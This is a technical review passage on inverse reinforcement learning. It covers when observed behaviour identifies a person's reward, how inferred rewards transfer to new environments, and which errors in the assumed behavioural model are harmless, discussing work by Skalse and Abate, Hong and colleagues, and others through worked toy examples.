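A limit on the size of rewards therefore helps. If every step in this world must be worth between −10 and 10 points, the potentials of A and B can differ by at most about 11, and lowering the discount factor to 0.82 can't change the best plan. But the limit has to be small relative to the rewards that drive the person's choices. If the trip from A to B were worth 0.01 points instead of 1, a potential of 0.9 at B would be enough to make a machine with a discount factor of 0.89 choose the wrong plan.

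Large hidden rewards are also fairly common in human life. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1.1 points by crossing a road directly and would lose a million points if a car killed her, which happens once in ten million crossings. Crossing is worth 1.1 − 0.1 = 1 point to her, so she behaves just like someone who gains 1 point and is indifferent to death. If heavier traffic makes crossing ten times as dangerous, it is worth only 0.1 points to her but still 1 point to the indifferent person. An algorithm that prefers small rewards will avoid inventing extreme ones, but here it would miss the large penalty for being killed.

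Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward can avoid some of their negative results. For example, no two rewards can differ by S′-redistribution if rewards never depend on the next state, and no two can differ by potential shaping if only one transition is rewarded. Both the person's reward and the one the algorithm infers must satisfy the restriction. The paper also sketches an argument that if the true reward is probably simple, and all simple rewards that fit the behaviour are close to each other, an algorithm that looks for simple rewards will probably find a good one. It leaves the details for particular priors to others.

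Even rewards that don't depend on the next state can differ by γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), as Skalse and Abate also note. This is the ambiguity that the economists found, and its expectation is taken under the old transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the expectation is no longer correct, and a large potential Φ can again distort the ranking. The economists' models are therefore vulnerable to the same problem.

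Rewards learned from human comparisons have a partial advantage, because noisy comparisons of complete trajectories rule out S′-redistribution, though not potential shaping. Skalse and Abate show that potential shaping preserves preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state, whatever process generates them. If people's mistakes follow the assumed formula, a reward learned this way therefore still works when transition probabilities change, provided no new transitions become possible. It may fail if the discount factor changes.

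### Learning from more than one environment

One remedy is to observe the same person under different conditions. Suppose the commuter catches her connection nine times in ten, and her choices show that the route with a change is worth −4.3 to her. A new timetable then reduces this to seven times in ten, and her choices show that the route's value has fallen to −4.9. The only pair of rewards that fits both values is −4 for catching the connection and −7 for missing it. The woman who enjoys missing trains would have valued the route at −2.9 under the new timetable.

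Potentials require a more general condition, which Cao and colleagues supplied for entropy-regularised behaviour. Suppose an observer sees behaviour under the same reward in two environments. A false reward fits both only if it differs from the true one by some potential Φ₁ in the first environment and some potential Φ₂ in the second, so that for every state and action

Φ₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[Φ₁(s′)] = Φ₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[Φ₂(s′)]

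If this equation holds only when the potentials are constant, the observer can determine the reward up to a constant. In the two-state world with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the equations for staying give 0.1 Φ₁ = 0.11 Φ₂ in each state. Substituting this into the equation for going gives Φ₁(A) = Φ₁(B), so the potential is constant and the two observations together determine the reward up to a constant.

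In 2022, Rolland and others turned this into a test a computer can run. They wrote the equations as a matrix and showed that the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix is one less than twice the number of states. They also gave conditions under which data from several experts are enough to plan well in a particular new environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous. When the data come from different people, this approach makes the strong assumption that they all have the same reward. Observing one person in two environments is safer if her preferences haven't changed in between.

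Some ambiguities in an inferred reward remain no matter how many environments a person is observed in. For example, her behaviour may not reveal whether she likes Fridays, because Fridays come whatever she does. This matters only if the reward is used in an environment where people's actions can affect what day it is.

In 2016, Amin and Singh considered an observer who designs the environments. They showed that if she can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, she can learn as much about the reward as behaviour can ever reveal, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If she has to choose from a limited set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is nearly the best strategy. A psychologist could change the environment this way in a computer game, but could hardly do so when studying decisions about someone's career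 or health.

All these results are weaker when the observer has only a sample of behaviour. The discount factors 0.90 and 0.89 pass the rank test, but they are too similar to help much in practice. Suppose the observer wants to use the reward at a discount factor of 0.5, where a potential of 1.25 at B is enough to make staying as good as going. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.89, the true reward predicts that someone at B goes 61.6% of the time, and the false reward predicts 61.4%. Even if the observer knew the behaviour at 0.90 exactly, separating these predictions by two standard errors would take nearly 400,000 visits to B. Watching someone whose discount factor is 0.5 would take only about 150 visits, because the two rewards then predict 58% and 50%.

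In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that a reward has to be correct up to a constant to work in general under new transition probabilities and constraints. In 2024, they proved that passing the rank test does not guarantee transfer when the observer has only demonstrations. They replaced the test with a measure of how much the transition probabilities differ, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetermined. If two experts act in environments that differ enough by this measure, the learned reward transfers to any transition probabilities.

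They also gave a condition under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to an environment that differs only slightly. This is compatible with the result of Skalse and Abate, who allow hidden rewards of any size. If the size of the hidden rewards is limited, a small enough change in the environment can cause only a small distortion.

### Assuming more about the reward

Inferring a reward from only one environment requires extra assumptions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the reward may change from step to step. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, such a reward has 4,000 entries, but the policy provides only 3,000 independent numbers. If the reward stays the same throughout, it has only 400 entries. Behaviour near the end of the task, when few steps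 remain to plan for, then helps to explain behaviour at the start.

Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward changes as seldom as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period until no single fixed reward fits the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable computing time. In another version, they assume that the reward combines a few unknown features, and use an approximate method to search for the smallest number of features. They report better transfer than existing methods in several grid worlds. But the proof concerns only the number of changes. If a person's reward changed more often than was needed to explain her behaviour, the algorithm would return a reward with fewer changes that fits her behaviour but is wrong.

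Lazzati and Metelli ask which policy to use in a new environment when no added assumptions narrow the set of compatible rewards. Many existing algorithms choose an arbitrary reward from this set, which may or may not work. A cautious designer could instead choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest. This requires a limit on the size of rewards, since otherwise every policy's greatest possible loss would be infinite. Even with a limit, such a policy is generally hard to compute.

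Their own method minimises the average loss over the compatible reward functions. A policy's score is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average score over many reward functions equals its score under the average of those functions. The designer therefore only needs to compute the average reward function, which they call the centroid, and plan with it.

The answer depends on which rewards go into the average. A common choice is to treat all values between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before any data arrive. In the two-state world with a discount factor close to 1, always going is then the best plan for about 29% of rewards, settling in A for 35% and settling in B for 35%. Staying in the current state is almost never best. Their alternative makes every deterministic policy equally likely under the optimality model, and they derive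 formulas for the average reward under each of the three standard behavioural models. This is a sensible default when nothing else is available, but it can't be used to learn a particular person's preferences, such as a pedestrian's fear of dying.

### When the environment includes another player

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies another form of the same problem, in games where a leader, such as a wildlife ranger who wants to deter poachers, commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The follower's choice probabilities depend on the expected reward of each action given the leader's policy, so the leader's mixture of actions plays the role of the transition probabilities.

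Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park on half of all days. A poacher who gains 1 point from hunting there whether or not she is present will behave the same way as one who gains 11 points when she is away and loses 9 when she is there, because both gain 1 point on average. More patrols would deter the second poacher but not the first, and the ranger can't tell which one she faces, however long she watches under the old schedule. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no algorithm that observes responses to only one fixed policy can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss will be below a certain positive level.

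They propose varying the patrols on purpose. Their algorithm chooses the policies that reveal the most about the follower's reward, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can beat this rate in the hardest games, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. The guarantee assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that he responds to each policy with the usual Boltzmann noise. The second assumption could fail if a poacher realised that the ranger was experimenting, since he might then have reason to behave differently.

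## Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless in the worst case?

The limits on identifying and transferring a reward apply even to an observer who knows exactly how a person's reward leads to her choices. Real observers have only a rough model of this, and they need to know which errors in it are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) answered this for the three standard behavioural models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

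### A definition of robustness

Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes, and g the process that really turns the person's reward into behaviour. If the person's reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*). She looks for a reward R_H that would produce this policy under her own model:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

Several rewards may satisfy this equation, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

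1. Every R_H that satisfies the equation is good enough as a substitute for R*, whatever R* is.
2. Every policy that g can produce is also one that f can produce.
3. Any two rewards that give the same policy under f are good enough as substitutes for each other.
4. f and g are different.

"Good enough" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, the same policy ordering. A later version of the definition requires only that the STARC distance between the two rewards is at most ε.

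The second condition excludes data that are impossible under the observer's model. If she assumes that people never vary their choices, no reward explains a man who takes the train on some days and the bus on others. Her algorithm's behaviour then depends on its implementation.

The third condition rules out models that avoid mistakes only by luck. Suppose there are four possible rewards, where R₁ is close to R₂ and R₃ is close to R₄, but the two pairs are far apart. The observer's model predicts the same policy for R₂ and R₃, so it can't distinguish two very different rewards. The observer may still never confuse them, but only because nobody follows that policy. The fourth condition requires the observer's model to differ from the real process. Without it, as Skalse and Abate note, the definition would also cover f = g, in which case it would reduce to the earlier test of whether ambiguity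 is harmless.

When the third condition holds, the harmless errors have a simple form. The model f is robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t replaces each reward with another that is good enough as a substitute. In other words, the person has to act as the observer's model predicts for somebody with an equivalent reward. The observer then infers that equivalent reward, or one from the same group, and loses nothing. The proof in the other direction is equally short. If f is robust, choose one of the rewards that the observer could infer for each true reward R, and call it t(R).

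### What each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate applied this test to the three standard models.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the policy ordering right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often | A wrong noise level β |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong weight α, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight α |
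| Optimal | None | None |

Under the Boltzmann model, people take better actions more often, so the observer concludes that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. This is correct whenever the person takes the best action most often, with any tied best actions equally frequent. It doesn't matter how she divides her remaining choices among the worse actions.

Suppose the woman in the canteen values soup at 3 points, pasta at 2 and stew at 0. She picks her favourite on half the days and each of the other dishes on a quarter, however bad they are. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers the rewards (0.69, 0, 0). The observer is right that soup is best but wrongly concludes that pasta and stew are equally good. A robot that maximises this reward brings soup every day, but if the soup runs out it may well bring stew.

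The condition must hold in every state and for every reward the person might have, but systematic biases violate it. A procrastinator puts off her work on most days although starting would be better, so the observer infers that waiting is best. A man who has never heard of the faster route always takes the slower one, so the observer infers that the slower route is better.

Even a person who fits another standard model can violate the condition. The commuter who follows the maximal causal entropy (MCE) model takes the direct train on 53% of mornings, because it offers her a choice of two good places to sit. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the direct train is about 0.1 points better than the route with a change, but it is 0.5 points worse. The two models leave the same ambiguity in the reward when each is correct, but an observer can't safely use one in place of the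 other.

Recovering the whole policy ordering is harder. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model recovers it only if the model's only error is in the noise level. A wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. This holds even if the noise level depends on the reward, as it would if people concentrated harder when more was at stake overall.

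However, the noise level must be the same in every state. In the two-state world with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose a person is more careful in B, with β = 2 there and β = 1 in A. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout gets the gap between going and staying right in A, at 0.526, but doubles it in B from 0.474 to 0.947. She still infers correctly that going is best in both states. But she ranks some of the imperfect plans wrongly:

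| Plan, starting in A | True shortfall from the best plan | Inferred shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Never leave A | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Go to B and stay there | 4.26 | 8.53 |

The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0.23. People probably attend more closely to some decisions than to others, so the theorem rules out a rather ordinary departure from the model.

The MCE model has the same limit. It recovers the policy ordering if the observer is wrong only about the weight α, because changing α is again equivalent to rescaling the reward. If only the optimal policies matter, the general test still applies, but Skalse and Abate could not turn it into an intuitive property of behaviour and did not state it as a theorem. They judge the model's robustness to be between that of the other two models.

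No error in the optimality model is harmless in the worst case. Even when the model is right, behaviour determines at most which policies are optimal, and each pattern of behaviour corresponds to exactly one set of optimal policies. Any other pattern is therefore either impossible under the model or implies different optimal policies. Suppose the woman in the canteen orders pasta by mistake once in a hundred days. An observer who assumes that she is always optimal has to conclude that she likes pasta as much as soup. A robot could then bring her pasta every day, and she would lose 1 point out of 3.

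The Boltzmann model tolerates more error because it provides more information than is needed to find the optimal policies. Some of that information can be wrong without affecting the choice of the best action. Ranking all policies requires all of the information except the scale, so only an error in the scale is harmless in that case.

Strictly, the Boltzmann results also require the person to take every action sometimes, since the model gives no action a probability of zero. Skalse and Abate expect that this requirement can usually be dropped, because a sensible algorithm would treat an action that never occurs as very unlikely rather than impossible.

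### A slightly wrong discount factor

The observer also has to assume a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either can lead the observer to infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies. Like the transfer theorems, these results cover all three standard models and many others.

This could be a common problem. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which one a person used. Published estimates of human discount rates also vary widely.

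The 2023 theorems required the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to nearly correct policies, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that this isn't guaranteed. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one by any amount, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be at a STARC distance of less than 0.5 from the true reward. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities. The discount-factor result needs the same mild condition on the environment as its counterpart for transfer.

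The proof uses two people who act alike but have different rewards. Suppose each can bet on a fair coin that the observer thinks lands heads 51% of the time. The first person gains 100 points for heads and loses 100 for tails, and the second person's payoffs are the reverse. Both know the coin is fair, so the bet is worth 0 to each of them and they behave identically. At the odds the observer believes in, the bet is worth 2 points to the first person and −2 to the second. The observer sees the same behaviour from both and infers the same reward, so she must be wrong about at least one of them.

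To get the number 0.5, write R₁ and R₂ for the two people's rewards and R_H for the inferred one. A distance can't be shortened by a detour, so

d(R₁, R₂) ≤ d(R₁, R_H) + d(R_H, R₂)

If the inferred reward is within a STARC distance of ε from both people's rewards, those two rewards are at most 2ε apart. Exactly opposite rewards have a STARC distance of 1, so for them ε must be at least 0.5.

In the coin example, the distances use the observer's mistaken odds. If they used the true odds, the third condition would fail instead. Some rewards that predict the same behaviour under the observer's model are exact opposites on a fair coin, so she can't tell from her data which one is right.

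Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal (at right angles), but by their own formula the angle is 60°. An inferred reward can be within 0.5 of each of two opposite rewards only if it makes the person indifferent to everything. Otherwise, it is at least about 0.71 from one of them, as in the transfer case.

These theorems compare the true and inferred rewards under one common discount factor and one common set of transition probabilities. An observer who keeps her mistaken assumption when she plans may do better than the theorems suggest. Under the Boltzmann model, she infers that the most frequent action is best, whatever discount factor she assumes. If she then plans with that discount factor in the same environment, she chooses the most frequent action. This is the right plan for anyone who usually chooses well, because the error in planning cancels the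 error in inference.

The protection disappears when somebody uses the reward with a different discount factor, even a correct one. The inferred reward may contain a large potential that was harmless under the old discount factor but can change the best plan under the new one, as in the earlier example where the discount factor changed from 0.90 to 0.89.

### Small errors in the observed policy

An observer might settle for a more modest guarantee, that the inferred reward will be close to the true one if the person's policy is always close to what the model predicts. This guarantee would also help when the model is correct but the data are limited, because a policy estimated from a sample always differs a little from the real one.

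Skalse and Abate proved that a model offers this protection exactly when it keeps different rewards apart. To tolerate every change in the policy of size up to δ with an error of at most ε, it must satisfy

d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies that f(R₁) and f(R₂) are more than δ apart

If two very different rewards produce nearly the same policy, a small change in behaviour can make a person with one reward act like a person with the other.

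No continuous model satisfies this requirement for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The Boltzmann and MCE models are both continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. Since 1 is the greatest possible STARC distance, the guarantee fails completely.

In the canteen example, the rewards (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) are exact opposites but lead to almost the same choices. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a woman with the first reward chooses soup on 33.6% of days, and a woman with the second on 33.1%. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 45,000 lunches, or more than 120 years at one lunch a day.

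Neither woman in the example cares much what she eats. The STARC distance measures a loss as a share of the reward at stake, so it treats a mistake about a hundredth of a point the same as a mistake about a million points. The example shows that an observer can't recover a preference that barely affects behaviour, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards close to zero may be unlikely, but prove that requiring a minimum size for the reward doesn't help. Adding 100 points to every dish gives (100.01, 100, 100) and (99.99, 100, 100). Both lists have a Euclidean length of about 173, but they produce the same two policies as before.

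However, nearly all of that length comes from points the woman gets no matter what she eats. A better minimum would apply to what remains after removing potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which would exclude this pair. Adding an upper limit on the same quantity would restore a guarantee for the Boltzmann and MCE models in any finite environment. Any two rewards within these limits that are at least ε apart must produce policies that differ by at least some fixed amount.

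The upper limit is needed because very large penalties make some actions so rare that the observer can learn almost nothing from their frequencies. Even with both limits, the fixed amount could be tiny, and the observer might need more data than is practical to collect. But the theorem doesn't show that small errors are dangerous when the person has clear preferences of moderate size.

### People who discount hyperbolically

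All three standard models discount a reward t steps away by γ^t. Psychologists have often found that people's choices fit a hyperbolic weight better:

d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where k sets how quickly the weight falls. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied what an observer can learn from people like this when she knows exactly how they discount.

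Their example is a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership gives her a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 at the next step, and the benefits give 30 at the step after that. Going home gives 0. With k = 1, the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and she wants to join. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

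Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals. With any other kind, "the best policy" can mean several things, and Skalse and Abate define three types of person. A resolute person sticks to her original plan, so she joins and exercises. A naïve person makes a new plan at each step without expecting to change her mind, so she joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she won't exercise and never joins. With exponential discounting, all three types follow an optimal policy.

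Skalse and Abate give each type a Boltzmann version, in which the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the value that this type of person assigns to it. They prove that behaviour determines the reward of a naïve or sophisticated person up to an adapted form of potential shaping, which allows any change in the reward that shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. No simple formula gives the new reward, but one can work it out backwards from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate leave open an exact description of the resolute model, because a resolute person's choice in a state can depend on when she arrives there.

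This kind of ambiguity doesn't affect the policy ordering under exponential discounting, but it can under hyperbolic discounting, as the example of a second woman at the gym shows.

| | Buying a membership | Exercising | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The second woman enjoys signing up, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. If both women are naïve, each values joining at 1 point and exercising at −1 when she faces the choice. With β = 1, each joins 73% of the time and, once a member, exercises 27% of the time.

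Suppose a friend wants to advise them according to a consistent plan with a discount factor of 0.9. Joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 points to the first woman, so she should do both. It is worth only 0.1 points to the second, who should join and go home because that is worth 1 point. The friend can't tell from their behaviour which woman needs encouragement, even if he watches for ever and knows exactly how they discount.

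Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any task that must end within a fixed number of steps. In such a task, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This result holds for every discount factor except the one equal to the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 in the gym example. Even with that factor, the problem arises in some environments unless the two ways of discounting agree over the whole length of the task.

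The ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to predict what the same kind of person will do in the same environment. It matters if she thinks the person's interests follow a more consistent plan than the person's behaviour does. Whether they do is a question about values, which the theorem does not settle.

This result concerns identifiability, since the observer makes no mistake about how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate leave it to future work to study an observer who assumes the wrong kind of discounting, such as one who assumes exponential discounting when the person discounts hyperbolically. They also don't ask which of the three types describes people best.

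### How far the worst case reaches

The results on misspecification assume finitely many states and actions. Most also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, although the theorems on small changes in the policy are relevant when data are limited. The results on non-exponential discounting mostly assume that every task ends within a fixed number of steps. In tasks that never end, hyperbolic discount weights can add up to infinity.

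The definition of robustness is also strict, because a single pair of rewards breaks a guarantee. The theorems do not measure how many such pairs exist or how likely a person is to have one of the rewards involved. Hong and others obtained a more favourable bound under stronger assumptions.

Skalse and Abate themselves relax several of these limits. As with transfer, restricting the rewards that the observer considers can help. The positive results carry over to a restricted set almost unchanged, and the negative ones may disappear. The earlier example of a single rewarded transition offers little reassurance, though, because in that case the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal.

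More useful restrictions are possible. In the two-state world, suppose the observer knows that staying earns nothing in either state, but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 when the Boltzmann-rational person's is 0.9. The observer infers from the person's choices that going from A to B earns 0.58 points and going back earns 0.42, when the true rewards are 1 and 0. Yet the STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions is only 0.03 at the true discount factor. Knowing the two rewards for staying removes the hidden potentials, and the large error in the discount factor then has little effect on the ranking of policies in this example.

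The earlier argument about simple rewards also applies here. Suppose the person's reward has a 95% chance of being simple, the algorithm chooses a simple reward whenever it can, and the model is robust on the set of simple rewards. Then the inferred reward is at least 95% likely to be good enough. Skalse and Abate don't identify a realistic set of human rewards on which the negative theorems fail.

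A person may be indifferent between several policies and choose among them by a rule the observer doesn't know. The observer can then treat each possible rule as a separate process and require robustness to all of them.

Skalse and Abate conclude that misspecification is a serious challenge when using IRL to learn what people want, and they recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining behavioural data with other data. Their theorems justify that caution when nothing is known about the reward in advance, but don't show that a particular algorithm with sensible limits on the rewards it considers will go badly wrong on human data.

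## How large is the damage in less extreme cases?

A guarantee that fails for one possible reward may still hold for almost all the people an observer meets. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the error in an inferred reward grows as the behavioural model gets worse. They proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem, then ran experiments with simulated and real players of computer games.

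They describe a reward by a short list of numbers θ, one of which might be the value of reaching a goal. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under her behavioural model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between her estimate and the true θ. The error in the behavioural model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts.

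### A tiny bias in the wrong place

Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging theorem for actions that form a continuum, like the angles of a steering wheel. It holds for any behavioural model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the KL divergence, however small. There could be a person whose behaviour stays within that limit of the model in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely choices are the recorded ones, yet whose reward the observer infers with a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

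In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if θ is close to 0 and high numbers if it is close to 1. The observer sees her choose 1 once and infers that θ is about 1. But she may have a θ near 0 and an unusual preference for a very narrow range of numbers ending at 1. The narrower this range is, the less her behaviour differs from the model overall, but the observed choice still falls inside it.

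Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to record. Such a person would also hardly ever produce these data, because the sliver where her probability density peaks is so narrow that she almost always picks a number outside it.

### A bound on the average error

The encouraging theorem is

E[ ‖θ_H − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ KL(π_true ‖ π_model) ]

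where θ* is the true reward, θ_H is the inferred one and c is a positive constant explained below. The average on the left is over data sets. The average on the right is over the states the person visits, so errors about situations she never gets into don't count.

With unlimited data, the proof takes two steps. The fit of a reward is the average log-probability that the observer's model gives to the person's actions. No model can fit better than the person's own choice probabilities, so moving from the true reward to the best-fitting one improves the fit by at most the KL divergence. If the fit curves downwards at a rate of at least c, and the true reward is at distance d from the best-fitting one, then the true reward fits worse by at least c d²/2. Therefore c d²/2 can't exceed the KL divergence, which is the theorem.

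Suppose the only unknown is how much more the woman in the canteen likes soup than pasta, and the true gap is 1 point. For that gap, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she chooses soup on 73% of days, but she chooses it on 70%. An observer who assumes the model therefore infers a gap of 0.85, an error of 0.15. The KL divergence between her actual choices and the model's prediction is 0.0024. If the observer knows that the gap is between −2 and 2, then c is 0.105 and the theorem limits the error to 0.21.

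If the gap could be anywhere between −10 and 10, c drops to 0.000045 and the limit rises to about 10 points. Someone who prefers soup by 9 points behaves almost exactly like someone who prefers it by 10, so the fit barely changes between those values. Large rewards weaken this guarantee, and large hidden rewards also cause the damage in the worst-case theorems.

Strictly, the theorem shows only that refining the behavioural model lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward, though Hong and colleagues conclude that the inferred reward will steadily improve. Suppose that half of all days are quiet and half are busy, and that the woman, who is more careful on quiet days, picks soup on 80% of quiet days and 66% of busy ones. An observer who expects 73% on both infers a gap of 0.99, because the observer's errors for the two kinds of day nearly cancel. The observer then learns exactly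 how the woman chooses on quiet days, but keeps the old model for busy ones. The average KL divergence halves, but the inferred gap falls to 0.87, which is further from the truth.

### What log-concavity demands

The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes. So if an action becomes less likely as a reward number rises, it can't become more likely again as the number rises further. In Hong and colleagues' example, making chocolate more rewarding will never make someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla switch to vanilla.

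They also give a counterexample, a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. This can happen if going up leads to a choice of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, while another direction leads to a prize worth 6. Going up is then best whenever either of the two prizes is worth more than 6. Many real decisions have this form, because people often choose a step that keeps several options open. Even the Boltzmann model can therefore violate the assumption when a person plans ahead.

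Strong log-concavity also rules out ambiguity about the reward. If potential shaping changes θ but not the policy, the probabilities stay constant along that change and have no curvature, so c would have to be zero. Hong and colleagues separately assume that only one reward fits the data best, and call identifiability "orthogonal" to their subject. The two problems are harder to separate than "orthogonal" suggests, because c is small whenever behaviour depends only weakly on some part of the reward.

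### Experiments with simulated and human players

Two further results apply the theorem to particular biases. If a person misjudges the transition probabilities, the KL divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and Δ is the greatest total difference between her beliefs and the truth for any action. If she is short-sighted, with a discount factor γ* when the observer assumes γ_H, the limit is

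2 |A| R_max |γ_H − γ*| / ((1 − γ_H)(1 − γ*))

Both limits fall to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, overestimating one outcome's probability by one percentage point and underestimating another's by the same amount gives a limit of 2,000. Assuming a discount factor of 0.98 for someone whose actual factor is 0.97 gives a limit of 667. By comparison, a divergence of only 5 would mean that the model gives typical choices a probability far below the real one. Only experiments can show how large the error usually is.

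The first experiments used three grids of 8 × 4 squares with walls, lava and a goal. The goal was worth 3 points, which the observer had to infer from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. A nearer "waypoint" was worth 1 point. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. One simulated person underestimated that chance and headed for the goal along risky paths. Another discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The observer assumed neither bias. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward was small when real behaviour diverged only slightly from assumed behaviour, and it grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

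In this example, the error in the inferred reward grows gradually with the error in the person's beliefs. If she values the goal at 3 points and reaches it 40% of the time, but believes she reaches it 45% of the time, she values the attempt at 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. An observer who knows the true odds would infer that the goal is worth 1.35/0.4 = 3.4 points to her. If she believed her chance was 70%, the observer would infer 5.3. The inferred reward cannot contain a large undetected potential because only one number is unknown and the waypoint's value is known.

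The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer used 10,000 recorded actions to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in. One simulated pilot misjudged the sideways thrust of the engines, and another had not finished learning to fly. The inferred position again became gradually less accurate as the bias grew.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten of their co-workers at Berkeley playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten players together and treated its policy as the true human behaviour. They gave the observer a series of models that blended near-perfect play with this human policy. The more of the human policy the blend contained, the smaller the error in the observer's estimate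 of the pad's position. They found the same pattern when they kept the observer's model fixed and blended the pilot's behaviour instead.

This is evidence that an ordinary human bias needn't cause a disaster. But each improved model was made by mixing in the exact answer, whereas a new psychological theory may correct one mistake and introduce another. The only unknown was also a single number in a game whose purpose everyone understood, so the experiment didn't test whether an observer could discover what people want when those people haven't been given a goal.

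### The dispute with Skalse and Abate

Skalse and Abate criticise this work. They argue that the squared distance between two rewards doesn't show whether the rewards rank policies alike, and that the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward is false in most real cases. They also call strong log-concavity an "opaque" condition and say that Hong and colleagues hardly examine it.

Hong and colleagues compare the rewards themselves because people infer a reward in order to use it in environments they haven't seen yet. Any small error will be magnified in some environment, so no theorem can limit the loss in performance unless the environment is known. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist and suggest using them in future work. Comparing rewards directly does little harm in their experiments, where the unknown is the value of a goal or the position of a pad. It matters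 more for a long list of rewards, where nearly equal numbers can correspond to opposite preferences, as in the canteen example.

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor causes a small error in the reward, while Skalse and Abate prove that the error in the reward cannot be guaranteed to be small. Both theorems are correct, and the objection about uniqueness explains why they don't conflict. Skalse and Abate's proof needs two people who behave alike but have very different rewards, and no such pair exists if only one reward fits the behaviour. The two theorems therefore apply to different sets of rewards.

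| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards allowed | Only one fits best | All, unless stated otherwise |
| Measure of error | Squared distance | STARC distance |
| What a guarantee covers | The average over data sets | Every possible reward |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Small error | Error of 0.5 or more possible |

The criticism about log-concavity is mostly fair. Hong and colleagues offer an intuition and a counterexample, and say their experiments show that many natural biases satisfy the condition. The experiments show only that the errors stayed small, which could also happen where log-concavity fails. However, the short proof above needs the condition only for the assumed model, which the observer can write down and check without knowing the person's real behaviour.

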